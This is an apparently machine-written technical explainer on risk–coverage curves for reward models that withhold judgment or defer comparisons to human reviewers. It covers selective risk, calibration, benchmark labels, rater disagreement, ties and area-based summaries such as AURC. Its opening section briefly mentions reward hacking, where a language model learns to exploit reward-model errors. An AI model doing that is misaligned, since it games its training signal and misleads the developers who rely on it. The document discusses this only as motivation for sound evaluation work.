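# Risk–coverage curves for reward models that abstain or defer to humans

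## How a reward model can withhold judgment

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two responses to the same prompt people would prefer. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges because collecting human judgments for every response would cost too much. Some of its predictions are less reliable than others, and one remedy is to let it withhold judgment on the comparisons where its confidence is lowest. A risk–coverage curve plots the model's error rate on the comparisons it still decides against the share of all comparisons it decides.

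In the usual training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and developers fit the reward model to their choices. A learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to earn higher predicted rewards. The reward model can also be used at answer time, as in best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Training on mathematics and code can often do without a learned reward because answers can be checked directly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that general conversation has no such check. Errors in the reward model directly affect training there, and the language model can learn to exploit them, which is called reward hacking.

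### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models assign each response a single number, the reward. The Bradley–Terry model turns two rewards into a probability:

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The margin, $m$, is the difference between the two rewards. With a margin of 1, the model predicts that people would prefer $y$ about 73% of the time, which is $1/(1+e^{-1})$. A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 2 gives about 88% and a margin of 3 gives about 95%.

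Training pushes these probabilities towards the recorded choices. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, gives the standard loss on each training pair as $-\log \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred response scores 1 point higher and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower.

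The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes no probability. A margin of 3 gives the same probability whether both responses are terrible or both are excellent. "Unsure" here always means unsure which response is better, so a withheld comparison doesn't indicate whether either response is good.

### Adding the option to withhold

A reward model that can withhold judgment has three parts: a predictor, which picks the response with the higher reward; an uncertainty score $u$, which orders comparisons from most to least trusted; and a threshold $t$. The model decides a comparison if $u \le t$ and otherwise abstains, meaning that it gives no verdict. The simplest uncertainty score comes free with the predictor: the smaller the margin in absolute terms, the higher the uncertainty. (Many papers use a confidence score instead and accept whatever lies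 above the threshold. Flipping the sign converts one into the other.)

Take $n$ comparisons with known reference labels, the verdicts against which one counts the model right or wrong. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the predictor is wrong on comparison $i$ and 0 if it is right. Then

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[u_i \le t], \qquad \text{selective risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[u_i \le t]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[u_i \le t]}$$

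where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. These are just counts. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) writes them with $C$ correct and $E$ wrong answers among $N$ questions: coverage is $(C+E)/N$ and selective risk is $E/(C+E)$.

Suppose a reward model gets 200 of 1,000 comparisons wrong when it has to decide all of them. With a threshold, it decides only 600 and gets 60 of those wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk falls from 20% to 10%. It would have gotten 140 of the 400 withheld comparisons wrong, or 35%, so withholding them avoids 140 errors but also loses 260 correct verdicts.

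If the threshold is low enough, the reward model decides nothing, and selective risk becomes zero divided by zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* calls it undefined there, while Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, set selective accuracy to 0 by convention. The choice affects only the zero-coverage end of a curve, but code that applies it silently can produce a strange spike in the plot.

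A real reward model for images gives similar numbers. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that predicts a variance along with each reward. Keeping only the half of the comparisons with the lowest variance raised accuracy from 79.40% to 90.10%, so selective risk fell from 20.6% at full coverage to 9.9% at 50% coverage. The removed half therefore contained about three quarters of all the errors, but 68.7% of its verdicts were correct.

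Besides applying a threshold, a developer can train a model with an explicit "I don't know" among its possible outputs. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a small decision model distilled from larger ones, separates the two mechanisms: a user can impose any threshold after training, whereas the model learns the "I don't know" from its training targets. A learned yes-or-no option produces one level of coverage and one error rate, and so only a single point on a risk–coverage plot. Drawing a curve requires a score on which the threshold can be varied. In *Deep Gamblers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) get both a learned option and a score by training a classifier with an extra output for abstention and using the value of that output to measure uncertainty.

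### What happens to a withheld comparison

When a reward model abstains, it gives no verdict on a comparison. Whoever runs the system must still decide how to handle that comparison, and their choice changes what counts as success. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about deploying AI agents in companies, makes a related distinction between selective prediction, where a system abstains on some cases, and learning to defer, where a case passes to a downstream decision-maker.

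A developer who is preparing training data can drop an uncertain comparison without getting another verdict on it. *RewardUQ* lists several projects that filter out uncertain samples during training, and others that keep them but penalise their rewards. In the example above, dropping comparisons takes the developer from 1,000 labels of which 20% are wrong to 600 of which 10% are wrong. Selective risk gives the error rate of the remaining labels, but it doesn't show whether the filtering helped, because it also removed 260 correct labels, and the 400 dropped comparisons are disproportionately close calls. The filtering succeeds if the language model turns out better after training on the smaller, cleaner set.

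Deferring means passing the comparison to someone or something else and using that verdict. With a human reviewer, the number to watch is the system error, the error rate over all comparisons once the reviewers' verdicts are in. If $c$ is coverage, $R$ is selective risk and $h$ is the reviewers' error rate on the withheld comparisons, then

$$\text{system error} = c\,R + (1-c)\,h$$

With $c = 0.6$ and $R = 0.1$, the system error is 12% if reviewers err on 15% of the cases they receive. If they err on 35%, it is 20%, the same as without any human review.

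That second case is plausible. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preferences over chatbot responses. If one annotator provides the reference label and another acts as the reviewer, $h$ would be about 37% and the system error 20.8%, slightly worse than with no review. Agreement may be even lower on the comparisons reviewers see, because those are hard for the reward model and the 63% figure covers the whole dataset.

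The third option is to send withheld cases to a stronger model, which uses more computation rather than people's time. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists a more powerful model, a human expert and further data collection as destinations for these cases. The same formula applies, with $h$ now standing for the stronger model's error rate. If both models learned from similar preference data, they may fail on the same comparisons. In that case $h$ stays near 35% and the second model mostly repeats the first model's mistakes. The stronger model's average accuracy on all comparisons would not reveal this.

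Two uncertainty scores with identical risk–coverage curves can lead to very different system errors when human reviewers judge the withheld comparisons. Suppose both scores reach 10% selective risk at 60% coverage. The first withholds comparisons on which people are split, and reviewers err on 35% of them. The second withholds comparisons that are unlike anything in the reward model's training data but easy for a person, and reviewers err on 5% of them. The system error, which counts mistakes by both the reward model and the reviewers, is 20% with the first score and 8% with the second. For someone filtering training data, selective risk would not distinguish the two scores.

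*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates these two kinds of difficulty into ambiguity rejection, which covers regions where the model cannot recover the right answer even with more data, and novelty rejection, which covers cases too far from the training examples. These roughly correspond to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from disagreement or noise in the preferences themselves, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little relevant data. The match is loose because ambiguity rejection also covers cases where the model is too simple for the task, and a human reviewer may judge those cases very well.

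In best-of-N sampling, a user is waiting for an answer, so the system can drop a comparison only if it has a fallback, such as returning the first response or declining to answer.

### Calibration and ordering

A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities it outputs match observed frequencies. For example, among the comparisons where it gives its choice a 73% chance of being right, it is right 73% of the time. A model orders comparisons well if its errors are concentrated among those where its confidence is lowest. Risk–coverage curves depend only on this ordering, not on calibration.

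Two hypothetical reward models are each right on 80% of 1,000 comparisons. Model A gives a probability of 80% every time, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't rank comparisons by how likely it is to be right. A threshold accepts either all of them or none, and picking comparisons at random leaves selective risk at 20% at any coverage. Model B gives 99% on 600 comparisons and is right on 90% of them; on the other 400 it gives 97% and is right on 65%. It is very overconfident. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual frequency weighted by group size, is $0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times 32 = 18.2$ percentage points, compared with 0 for model A. But a threshold at 98% gives model B 60% coverage with 10% selective risk, so it is clearly better than model A for deciding which comparisons to send to reviewers.

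Mapping model B's 99% to 90% and its 97% to 65% makes it perfectly calibrated on these data but doesn't change its risk–coverage curve, because the comparisons stay in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot argue more generally that recalibration that preserves the direction of the scores rarely alters their ranking, so it does little for selective prediction. They note that earlier studies disagreed, with one arguing that calibration can harm abstention and another finding that temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant, can help. For a reward model that uses the size of its margin as the uncertainty score, temperature scaling can't change the risk–coverage curve, because dividing every margin by the same positive number changes all the probabilities but keeps the comparisons in the same order.

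Calibration matters later, when someone has to choose a threshold. *GLiDE* says that calibration determines whether confidence has a stable operational meaning on the population where the model will run. A user who sets model B to decide only when its confidence is at least 98% might reasonably expect an error rate of at most 2%, but would get 10%.

Rabanser and Papernot also compare a model's ordering with that of an oracle that accepts every correct decision before any wrong one. For a model with 80% accuracy, the oracle has zero selective risk up to 80% coverage, after which it has to accept errors. At 60% coverage, Model B is 10 points short of the oracle. A better uncertainty score could close only part of that gap. They attribute the gap to label noise, limits of the model, ranking errors, sampling noise, and a remainder that covers flawed optimisation and shifts in the data. When annotators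 agree with one another about 63% of the time, label noise probably accounts for a large part of the gap.

### Where the idea comes from

The reject option began in character recognition. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory and considered, as one criterion, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the two rates. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) gives the rule for two classes, which is to reject whenever the larger of the two probabilities falls below a threshold. The threshold is at least one half and is determined by the relative losses from an error and a rejection.

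Under the Bradley–Terry model, the larger probability reaches $t$ exactly when the absolute margin reaches $\ln(t/(1-t))$, so Chow's rule can be applied as a threshold on the margin. With a 90% probability threshold, the reward model withholds judgment on every comparison with an absolute margin below about 2.2. The rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct, but a reward model only estimates them, so other uncertainty scores can outperform the margin.

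In *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, Geist and Wilkinson analysed a recognisable precursor of the risk–coverage curve, using classifications of handwritten digits and confidence data from more than 25 organisations. A simple function fitted error against rejection rate very well up to 15% rejection. It corresponded to what they called an inherently inefficient rejection process, meaning one that ordered the classifications poorly by likelihood of error.

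*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gave the risk–coverage trade-off its modern name and defined both quantities as expectations over the underlying population. El-Yaniv and Wiener wanted a system that takes an error limit, say 2%, and returns a classifier that meets it with the greatest possible coverage. Their theory covers noise-free problems, where some rule in the candidate set classifies everything correctly. There, the best way to guarantee zero error is to reject any case on which the rules that fit the training data disagree. With infinitely many candidate rules, this can mean rejecting everything. Human preferences are noisy, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Many reward models now use disagreement to estimate uncertainty, however, by measuring the spread of predictions across an ensemble, a set of models trained separately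 on the same task.

### The order of work

Deploying such a system takes five steps, each of which depends on the one before it. A team first settles the reference labels, because every error count depends on them. It then draws a curve for each candidate uncertainty score, using the same comparisons for all of them. Third, it compares the scores at the coverage it plans to use. AURC and AUGRC, which summarize a curve by the area under it, are useful for a first look, but they also average over coverage levels that nobody may intend to use. Fourth, the team estimates how many comparisons reviewers can handle, what each review costs, and how often reviewers are wrong on the comparisons they would actually receive. Finally, it sets the threshold using comparisons that it did not use to choose the score.

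## Choosing the test comparisons and deciding what counts as an error

Errors are counted against the reference labels, so wrong labels distort the risk–coverage curve, and collecting more comparisons labeled the same way doesn't correct the distortion.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a mistake that raters could easily share with a reward model. The model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, got 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" got 4.47, and a longer version of that wrong answer got 4.66. If a hurried rater also prefers the longest answer, the reference label matches the reward model's choice and the mistake is counted as a correct decision.

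### Four kinds of reference label

The cheapest way to label a comparison is to record one person's choice. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which includes 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous language models. Each comparison has a single user's vote. That vote is a sensible label for testing whether a reward model predicts what another user will pick, but a poor one for testing whether it prefers true answers, because a vote can reflect a slip, personal taste or a false belief.

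Using the majority label from several raters removes many of the slips. If each rater errs on 20% of comparisons, independently of the others, a majority of three errs on 10.4% and a majority of five on 5.8%. This improvement depends entirely on the raters' independence. When most people share a false belief, adding raters only makes the wrong label look more reliable.

A specialist with enough time, a search engine or a code interpreter can catch mistakes that ordinary raters share, but this checking is slow. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed 20 graduate-level researchers on a sample of 50 questions. These researchers needed 7.3 minutes per comparison when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when a single model had written all of them. At the slower rate, 1,000 comparisons take about 173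 hours.

Labels depend much less on raters' beliefs when answers can be checked, for example with unit tests for code or known solutions to mathematics problems. Frick and colleagues assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Checking only the final answer can accept a lucky multiple-choice guess with nonsensical reasoning, so they generally discard prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. Labels based on checkable answers also don't cover tone or tact.

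Raters' shared mistakes do the most damage where the reward model is confident. The earlier model decides 600 of 1,000 comparisons and gets 60 of them wrong by the raters' labels. Suppose the raters shared a false belief on another 50 of the 600, and the model, having learned from similar people, repeats it with a large margin. Those 50 count as correct under the raters' labels. If specialists change only those labels, the errors rise from 60 to 110 and selective risk from 10% to 18.3%. A team that can't afford specialists for the whole test set can give them a random sample of the comparisons the model would decide.

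### What four public benchmarks use

Liu and colleagues labeled the code and mathematics parts of RM-Bench with unit tests and known answers. For chat, they had GPT-4o write correct responses, injected factual errors to produce the wrong ones, and asked human annotators to confirm both. For safety, the better response rightly helps or refuses.

PPE Correctness, the other part of PPE, takes its prompts from five established benchmarks and uses their checkers to decide which responses are correct. For each prompt, one language model writes 32 responses, and each comparison pairs a correct response with an incorrect one. The model made the mistakes in the incorrect responses without being asked to, whereas the errors in RM-Bench's chat part are artificial.

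In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) labeled responses differently in each of six domains. They used programs to check whether a response followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". In mathematics, they chose the presumed solution by majority vote among sampled answers, and people then verified every item. For factuality, GPT-4o labeled the responses and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the labels; the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. In the Focus domain, which tests whether a response stays on topic, the label followed from how they produced the response, and they verified the method but not every instance.

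*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) takes all its preference labels from GPT-4, which scores each response on a 5-point scale, and the higher-scoring response counts as preferred. On 200 sampled comparisons, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. A reward model that matched those annotators perfectly would therefore have a risk of about 25% on the helpfulness part, while one that copied GPT-4 would have none.

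| Benchmark | Prompts | Comparisons | Source of the reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 5,289, without the Ties domain | Programs, language models and manual checks, depending on the domain |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 | 11,943 | Tests and known answers; human checks for chat |
| RMB | 3,197 | over 18,000 | GPT-4 scores |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 | 12,775 | Checkers from the source benchmarks |

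Labels from a language model can hide shared mistakes just as human labels can. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preferences, Skywork and the Tulu mixture, and the Tulu preferences are GPT-4o's judgments. For five 8B-class starting models, factuality scores were 8 to 13 points higher after training on Tulu than after training on Skywork. The models may have learned more about facts from Tulu, but GPT-4o also helped label the factuality test, so part of the gain could be agreement with GPT-4o's habits, including its errors.

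The official RewardBench 2 score also uses a different unit. Outside the Ties domain, the model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing is wrong 75% of the time, compared with 50% when there are two responses. The table splits each of these four-response items into three comparisons. Selective risks from the two formats can't go on the same plot.

### Disagreement and the risk floor

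If raters disagree with one another, no reward model can agree with all of them. Wang and colleagues measured disagreement on two datasets with repeated annotations. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, and according to *ResponseRank* (2025), each has votes from two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. For overall preference, 45.64% of examples had at least one annotator who preferred one response and at least one who preferred the other. Disagreement was much rarer on harmlessness, where 87.11% of examples had fully consistent annotations.

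In HelpSteer2, annotators rated individual responses from 0 to 4, and for 43.49% of examples their helpfulness ratings differed by at least 2 points. A strict rater and a lenient one can give the same response a 1 and a 3 and still agree on which of two responses is better, so this figure isn't the rate of disagreement on comparisons. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) subtracts each annotator's scores for the two responses and finds diverging preferences in 24% of HelpSteer2 examples, after filtering out those with only ties or slight preferences.

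Disagreement in the reference labels limits how low measured risk can go. Suppose a reward model always picks the better response, but someone has flipped 10% of the reference labels at random. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the model appears to get 100 wrong. If it abstains on half of them, about 50 of the 500 it decides will still have flipped labels, because the flips are unrelated to the content of the comparisons. Its measured risk is therefore 10% at every coverage, apart from sampling noise, whichever uncertainty score it uses to abstain.

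For an imperfect model with true selective risk $R$ and a random flip rate $\varepsilon$,

$$\text{measured risk} = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)R$$

With 10% of labels flipped, a true risk of 20% measures as 26% and a true risk of 10% measures as 18%. The noise raises the whole curve and shrinks the gap between the curves of any two uncertainty scores by a fifth, but on average it doesn't change which score is better.

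Real disagreement is less evenly spread. Suppose raters agree on 800 comparisons and split evenly on the other 200, and each reference label comes from one rater. A perfect model again shows 10% risk at full coverage, but if its uncertainty score rates all the disputed comparisons as the most uncertain, measured risk falls to zero at 80% coverage. A score that detects disputes therefore improves the curve without finding any real mistakes by the model. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that models can partly recognise disputed cases. Their reward model draws many possible rewards for each response, and these formed separate clusters for 55.5% of HelpSteer2 examples whose helpfulness ratings ranged over more than 1 point, compared with 37.6% of the others.

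A team can roughly estimate the floor from how often two raters disagree. If each independently departs from the better answer with probability $\varepsilon$, they disagree with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The 63% agreement on Anthropic-HH then implies that $\varepsilon$ is about 25%. In Feng and colleagues' human study, verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of comparisons between answers from different models and 33.2% of comparisons between answers from the same model, so $\varepsilon$ is about 8% and 21% respectively. Same-model comparisons are closer to what a reward model scores in RLHF. These last two estimates are approximate because the study showed the two responses in opposite orders to different people, so order may have caused some of the conflicts.

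It is better to measure rater disagreement at each coverage level, among the comparisons the reward model decides. With four votes per comparison, a team can check how often one rater contradicts a majority of the other three. If this rate and the measured risk fall together as coverage shrinks, the uncertainty score is probably detecting disputed comparisons more than model errors.

### Ties and position swaps

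Ties are common. In a version of MultiPref filtered by length, 26.32% of annotations are ties, and *ResponseRank* ignores them in both training and evaluation. Frick and colleagues also exclude tied votes when they compute accuracy. Excluding ties is reasonable for counting errors, since neither choice is wrong, but it distorts coverage. Suppose 260 of 1,000 comparisons are ties, and the reward model decides 80% of the clear ones but only 30% of the ties. A team that tests without ties would expect to send reviewers 20% of the comparisons, but would send them 33%. The team should draw the curve on comparisons with a clear label, then run the tied ones through the same threshold and add those the model defers to the expected workload. Comparisons that split raters evenly should be handled the same way, because they have no majority label.

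RewardBench 2 has a domain for questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Its score depends on whether the model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between the two groups exceeds the spread among the correct answers. This domain is a useful check on the margin as an uncertainty score, because a model that gives "red" a much higher reward than "green" has a large margin between two equally good answers.

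The reward model can also produce a tie, especially if it is a language model that rates responses from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues give half credit when the correct response shares the top rating with one other. By the same rule, a tied comparison counts as half an error, and it ranks among the most uncertain predictions.

The order of two responses can change the margin given by a reward model that reads them together, but not by one that scores each separately. On 1,120 pairs of answers, Feng and colleagues found that swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 25.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. If a test file always lists the preferred response first, a model biased towards the first position will appear highly accurate.

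Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, train their pairwise reward model on both orders of the two responses to reduce position bias. In testing, an evaluator can run both orders, reverse the sign of one predicted margin, average the two margins, and record a single decision. The disagreement between the orders can serve as an uncertainty score. Counting the two orders as separate comparisons would double the apparent size of the test set but add very little information.

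### Several comparisons from one prompt

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect response written in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt and 11,943 in total. But if the reward model hasn't learned the fact a prompt depends on, it may get most of that prompt's nine comparisons wrong.

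A formula that treats all 11,943 comparisons as independent can therefore make the curve look far too precise. If errors within a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, nine comparisons are equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.5) = 1.8$ independent ones, and the whole benchmark is equivalent to about 2,390. At a 30% error rate, the 95% interval widens from ±0.8 to ±1.8 percentage points. The problem is worse at low coverage. At 10% coverage, the model decides 1,194 comparisons, which could come from as few as 133 prompts.

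The remedy is to resample prompts by drawing 1,327 at random with replacement, taking all nine comparisons for each, and recomputing the curve, perhaps 1,000 times. The interval to report at a given coverage is the middle 95% of the results. Comparing two uncertainty scores means using the same resampled prompts for both and computing the difference between their curves each time.

Annotators create clusters too. MultiPref drew its votes from 227 people, who averaged about 184 votes each, so one person's habits affect many labels. Where the data identify annotators, it is worth checking whether the result changes without the most prolific ones.

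### Familiar and unfamiliar material

A test set should contain comparisons like those in the reward model's training data and comparisons unlike them, with a separate curve for each. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2-Preference and used an uncertainty score designed to grow with distance from the training data. The score was consistently higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on HelpSteer2-Preference, including the part they held out for validation. Testing only on held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons would have missed many of the comparisons the model was unsure about.

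Pooling familiar and unfamiliar comparisons can make a crude uncertainty score look good. Suppose a reward model errs on 10% of 500 familiar comparisons and 30% of 500 unfamiliar ones, and the score only distinguishes between the two groups. On the pooled data, selective risk falls from 20% at full coverage to 10% at half coverage. Within each group, the curve is flat because the score doesn't help identify errors. The score would help a team that expects a mixture, but not one whose users stay on familiar topics. The coverage at a fixed threshold also depends on the mixture, so it can change after deployment.

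How unfamiliar a test is to a reward model depends on the source of the responses as well as the prompts. Malik and colleagues, who used 20 models to generate responses for RewardBench 2, found that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they were trained from. RM-Bench reuses public prompts from AlpacaEval, MATH and other sets, which may be in a reward model's training data, whereas about 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unseen human queries.

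### Keeping the data apart

A team needs three separate datasets: one to fit and choose the uncertainty score, one to set the threshold, and one to report the result. Suppose it tries 20 equally good scores, each with a true selective risk of 10%, on 300 decided comparisons. If their sampling errors were independent, the lowest measured risk would be about 6.8%. Sampling errors tend to be correlated when scores are tested on the same comparisons, so the real bias is smaller, but the chosen score will still tend to look better than it is. Setting the threshold on the same data adds a second bias, because the team will choose a threshold where the measured risk happens to be low.

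*Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a paper on written guidance for language-model judges, uses a simple split of RewardBench 2. It excludes the Ties domain, develops the guidance on 100 cases from each of the other five domains, and tests on the remaining 1,263. A team that also needs to set a threshold would have to divide the data again.

Wang and colleagues tuned their reward model's size and training settings on RewardBench 2, so the accuracy they report on it is probably somewhat too high. They ran their abstention tests on RMB and PPE Correctness, which they did not use for this tuning.

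All comparisons from one prompt need to go into the same part, so that a team doesn't tune its score on a concise version of an answer and then test it on the detailed version. Dividing RM-Bench into three equal parts by prompt leaves about 442 prompts in each, only 43 of them for chat. That is too few for a useful chat curve, so a team that cares mainly about conversation will have to collect its own comparisons.

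## Drawing the curve and summarising it in one number

To draw a risk–coverage curve, we need to know the reward model's uncertainty score for each test comparison and whether its choice matched the reference label.

1. Sort the comparisons from lowest uncertainty to highest.
2. Accept them one at a time in that order.
3. After accepting $k$ of the $n$ comparisons, count the errors so far, $E_k$.
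4. Plot selective risk, $E_k/k$, against coverage, $k/n$.

Dividing the same count by all $n$ comparisons, not just the accepted ones, gives generalized risk, $E_k/n$. This is the share of all comparisons on which the model makes a mistake that no reviewer sees. Accepting one more comparison can lower selective risk but never generalized risk. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed generalized risk as a better basis for summary numbers.

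Suppose a reward model gets three of ten comparisons wrong, and two uncertainty scores each rank the ten from most to least trusted. Score A puts the errors in positions 6, 7 and 8, and score B puts them in positions 1, 9 and 10.

| Comparisons decided | Errors so far, A | Selective risk, A | Errors so far, B | Selective risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
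| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.286 | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.333 | 2 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.300 | 3 | 0.300 |

Both curves end at 0.3, because at full coverage the uncertainty score no longer matters. They also meet at 60% coverage, with one error accepted under each score. A is better below that point and B is better above it.

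### Tied scores

Real uncertainty scores often tie. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that language models that state their confidence as a number tend to pick round values such as 0.8 and 0.9. They trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence, and partly rewarded it for varying the values. Without the reward term that discouraged near-identical values, the share of mathematics questions the model could answer at 5% risk fell from 42.4% to 30.2%.

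Most sorting code leaves tied cases in the order they appear in the file. Suppose a coarser version of score A gives the same value to the comparisons in positions 5 to 8, of which one is correct and three are errors. Selective risk at 50% coverage is then 0 if the correct one comes first of the four in the file and 20% otherwise.

*ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, removes this accident by averaging over every possible order within the tied group. If the group has $g$ comparisons and $b$ errors, and $s$ comparisons with $a$ errors come before it, the expected selective risk after accepting $j$ of the group is

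$$\frac{a + j\,b/g}{s + j}$$

Here that gives $(0 + 3/4)/5 = 15\%$ at 50% coverage. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) approximates the same average by breaking ties at random 50 times.

The averaged value describes a system that picks at random within the tied group. A plain threshold must accept the whole group or none of it, so the coarser score allows 40% or 80% coverage but nothing in between. Marking the reachable points on the plot is helpful.

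Ties at the top of the ranking need separate handling. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes an earlier implementation that lacked a proper endpoint for the curve. If a score gave its top value to 30% of the cases, the curve started at 30% coverage and the code treated the risk at lower coverage as zero, which favoured coarse scores. The fix extends the risk at the lowest reachable coverage back to zero coverage.

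### The summary numbers

AURC is the average selective risk over all $n$ steps:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E_k}{k}$$

Score A has an AURC of $(0.167 + 0.286 + 0.375 + 0.333 + 0.300)/10 = 0.146$, and score B has an AURC of 0.324. In the coarser version of A, AURC can range from 0.146 to 0.197 depending only on the order of tied items in the file. Averaging over the ties gives 0.173.

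No score can bring AURC to zero when the reward model makes mistakes, because full coverage includes all of them. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) therefore subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering, which puts every error last. With $E$ errors in total, the perfect ordering has

$$\text{AURC}^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\frac{i}{n-E+i}$$

In the example this is $(1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10)/10 = 0.065$. The difference, excess AURC, is 0.081 for A and 0.259 for B.

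AUGRC is the same kind of average taken over generalized risk:

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E_k}{n}$$

It comes to 0.12 for A and 0.13 for B.

Two other summaries each use a single point on the curve. Accuracy at fixed coverage is one minus the selective risk after accepting $\lceil cn \rceil$ comparisons, where $c$ is the chosen coverage. Coverage at fixed risk is the largest coverage at which selective risk is within a chosen limit. The word "largest" is needed because the curve can cross the limit several times. For example, with a 15% limit, score B has 80% coverage, even though its selective risk is above 15% at every coverage up to 60%.

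| Summary | Score A | Score B | Perfect ordering | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.146 | 0.324 | 0.065 | 0.300 |
| Excess AURC | 0.081 | 0.259 | 0 | 0.235 |
| AUGRC | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.165 |
| Accuracy at 50% coverage | 100% | 80% | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy at 80% coverage | 62.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 70% |
| Coverage at 10% risk | 50% | none | 70% | varies |
| Coverage at 15% risk | 50% | 80% | 80% | varies |

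Changing the risk limit from 10% to 15% reverses the order of the two scores. These readings describe only the test comparisons, and a threshold chosen from them is not guaranteed to keep risk within the limit on new ones.

Areas from different papers may not be comparable, even when the data are, because papers can calculate the area differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and averages between coverage $1/n$ and 1. That convention would change score B's area from 0.324 to 0.288 and leave score A's at 0.146. The difference shrinks as the test set grows, but it is simplest to compute every area with the same code.

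### When the area favours the wrong score

Score A has the lower AURC and AUGRC, but score B is the better choice if reviewers can take two of the ten comparisons and the reward model has to decide the other eight. Score A sends reviewers two comparisons the model already had right, so all three errors stay among the eight it decides and the selective risk is 37.5%. Score B sends reviewers two of the three errors, which lowers the selective risk to 12.5%, the same as a perfect ordering would give at this coverage.

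A team deciding only half the comparisons would want A, whose selective risk there is 0, against 20% for B. Neither area takes account of the coverage a team intends to use. (The final error rate also depends on how often the reviewers are right.)

Rodriguez and Rohrbach's experiments showed something similar, though they tested language models answering questions rather than reward models. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, two earlier training methods had similar AURCs, 6.1% and 6.4%. But at 5% risk, the first could answer 34.7% of the questions and the second could answer none.

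A team that knows only roughly what coverage it will use can average over part of the curve. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC when some range of risk or coverage is irrelevant. Averaging selective risk over coverages of 70%, 80% and 90% gives 0.331 for A and 0.163 for B.

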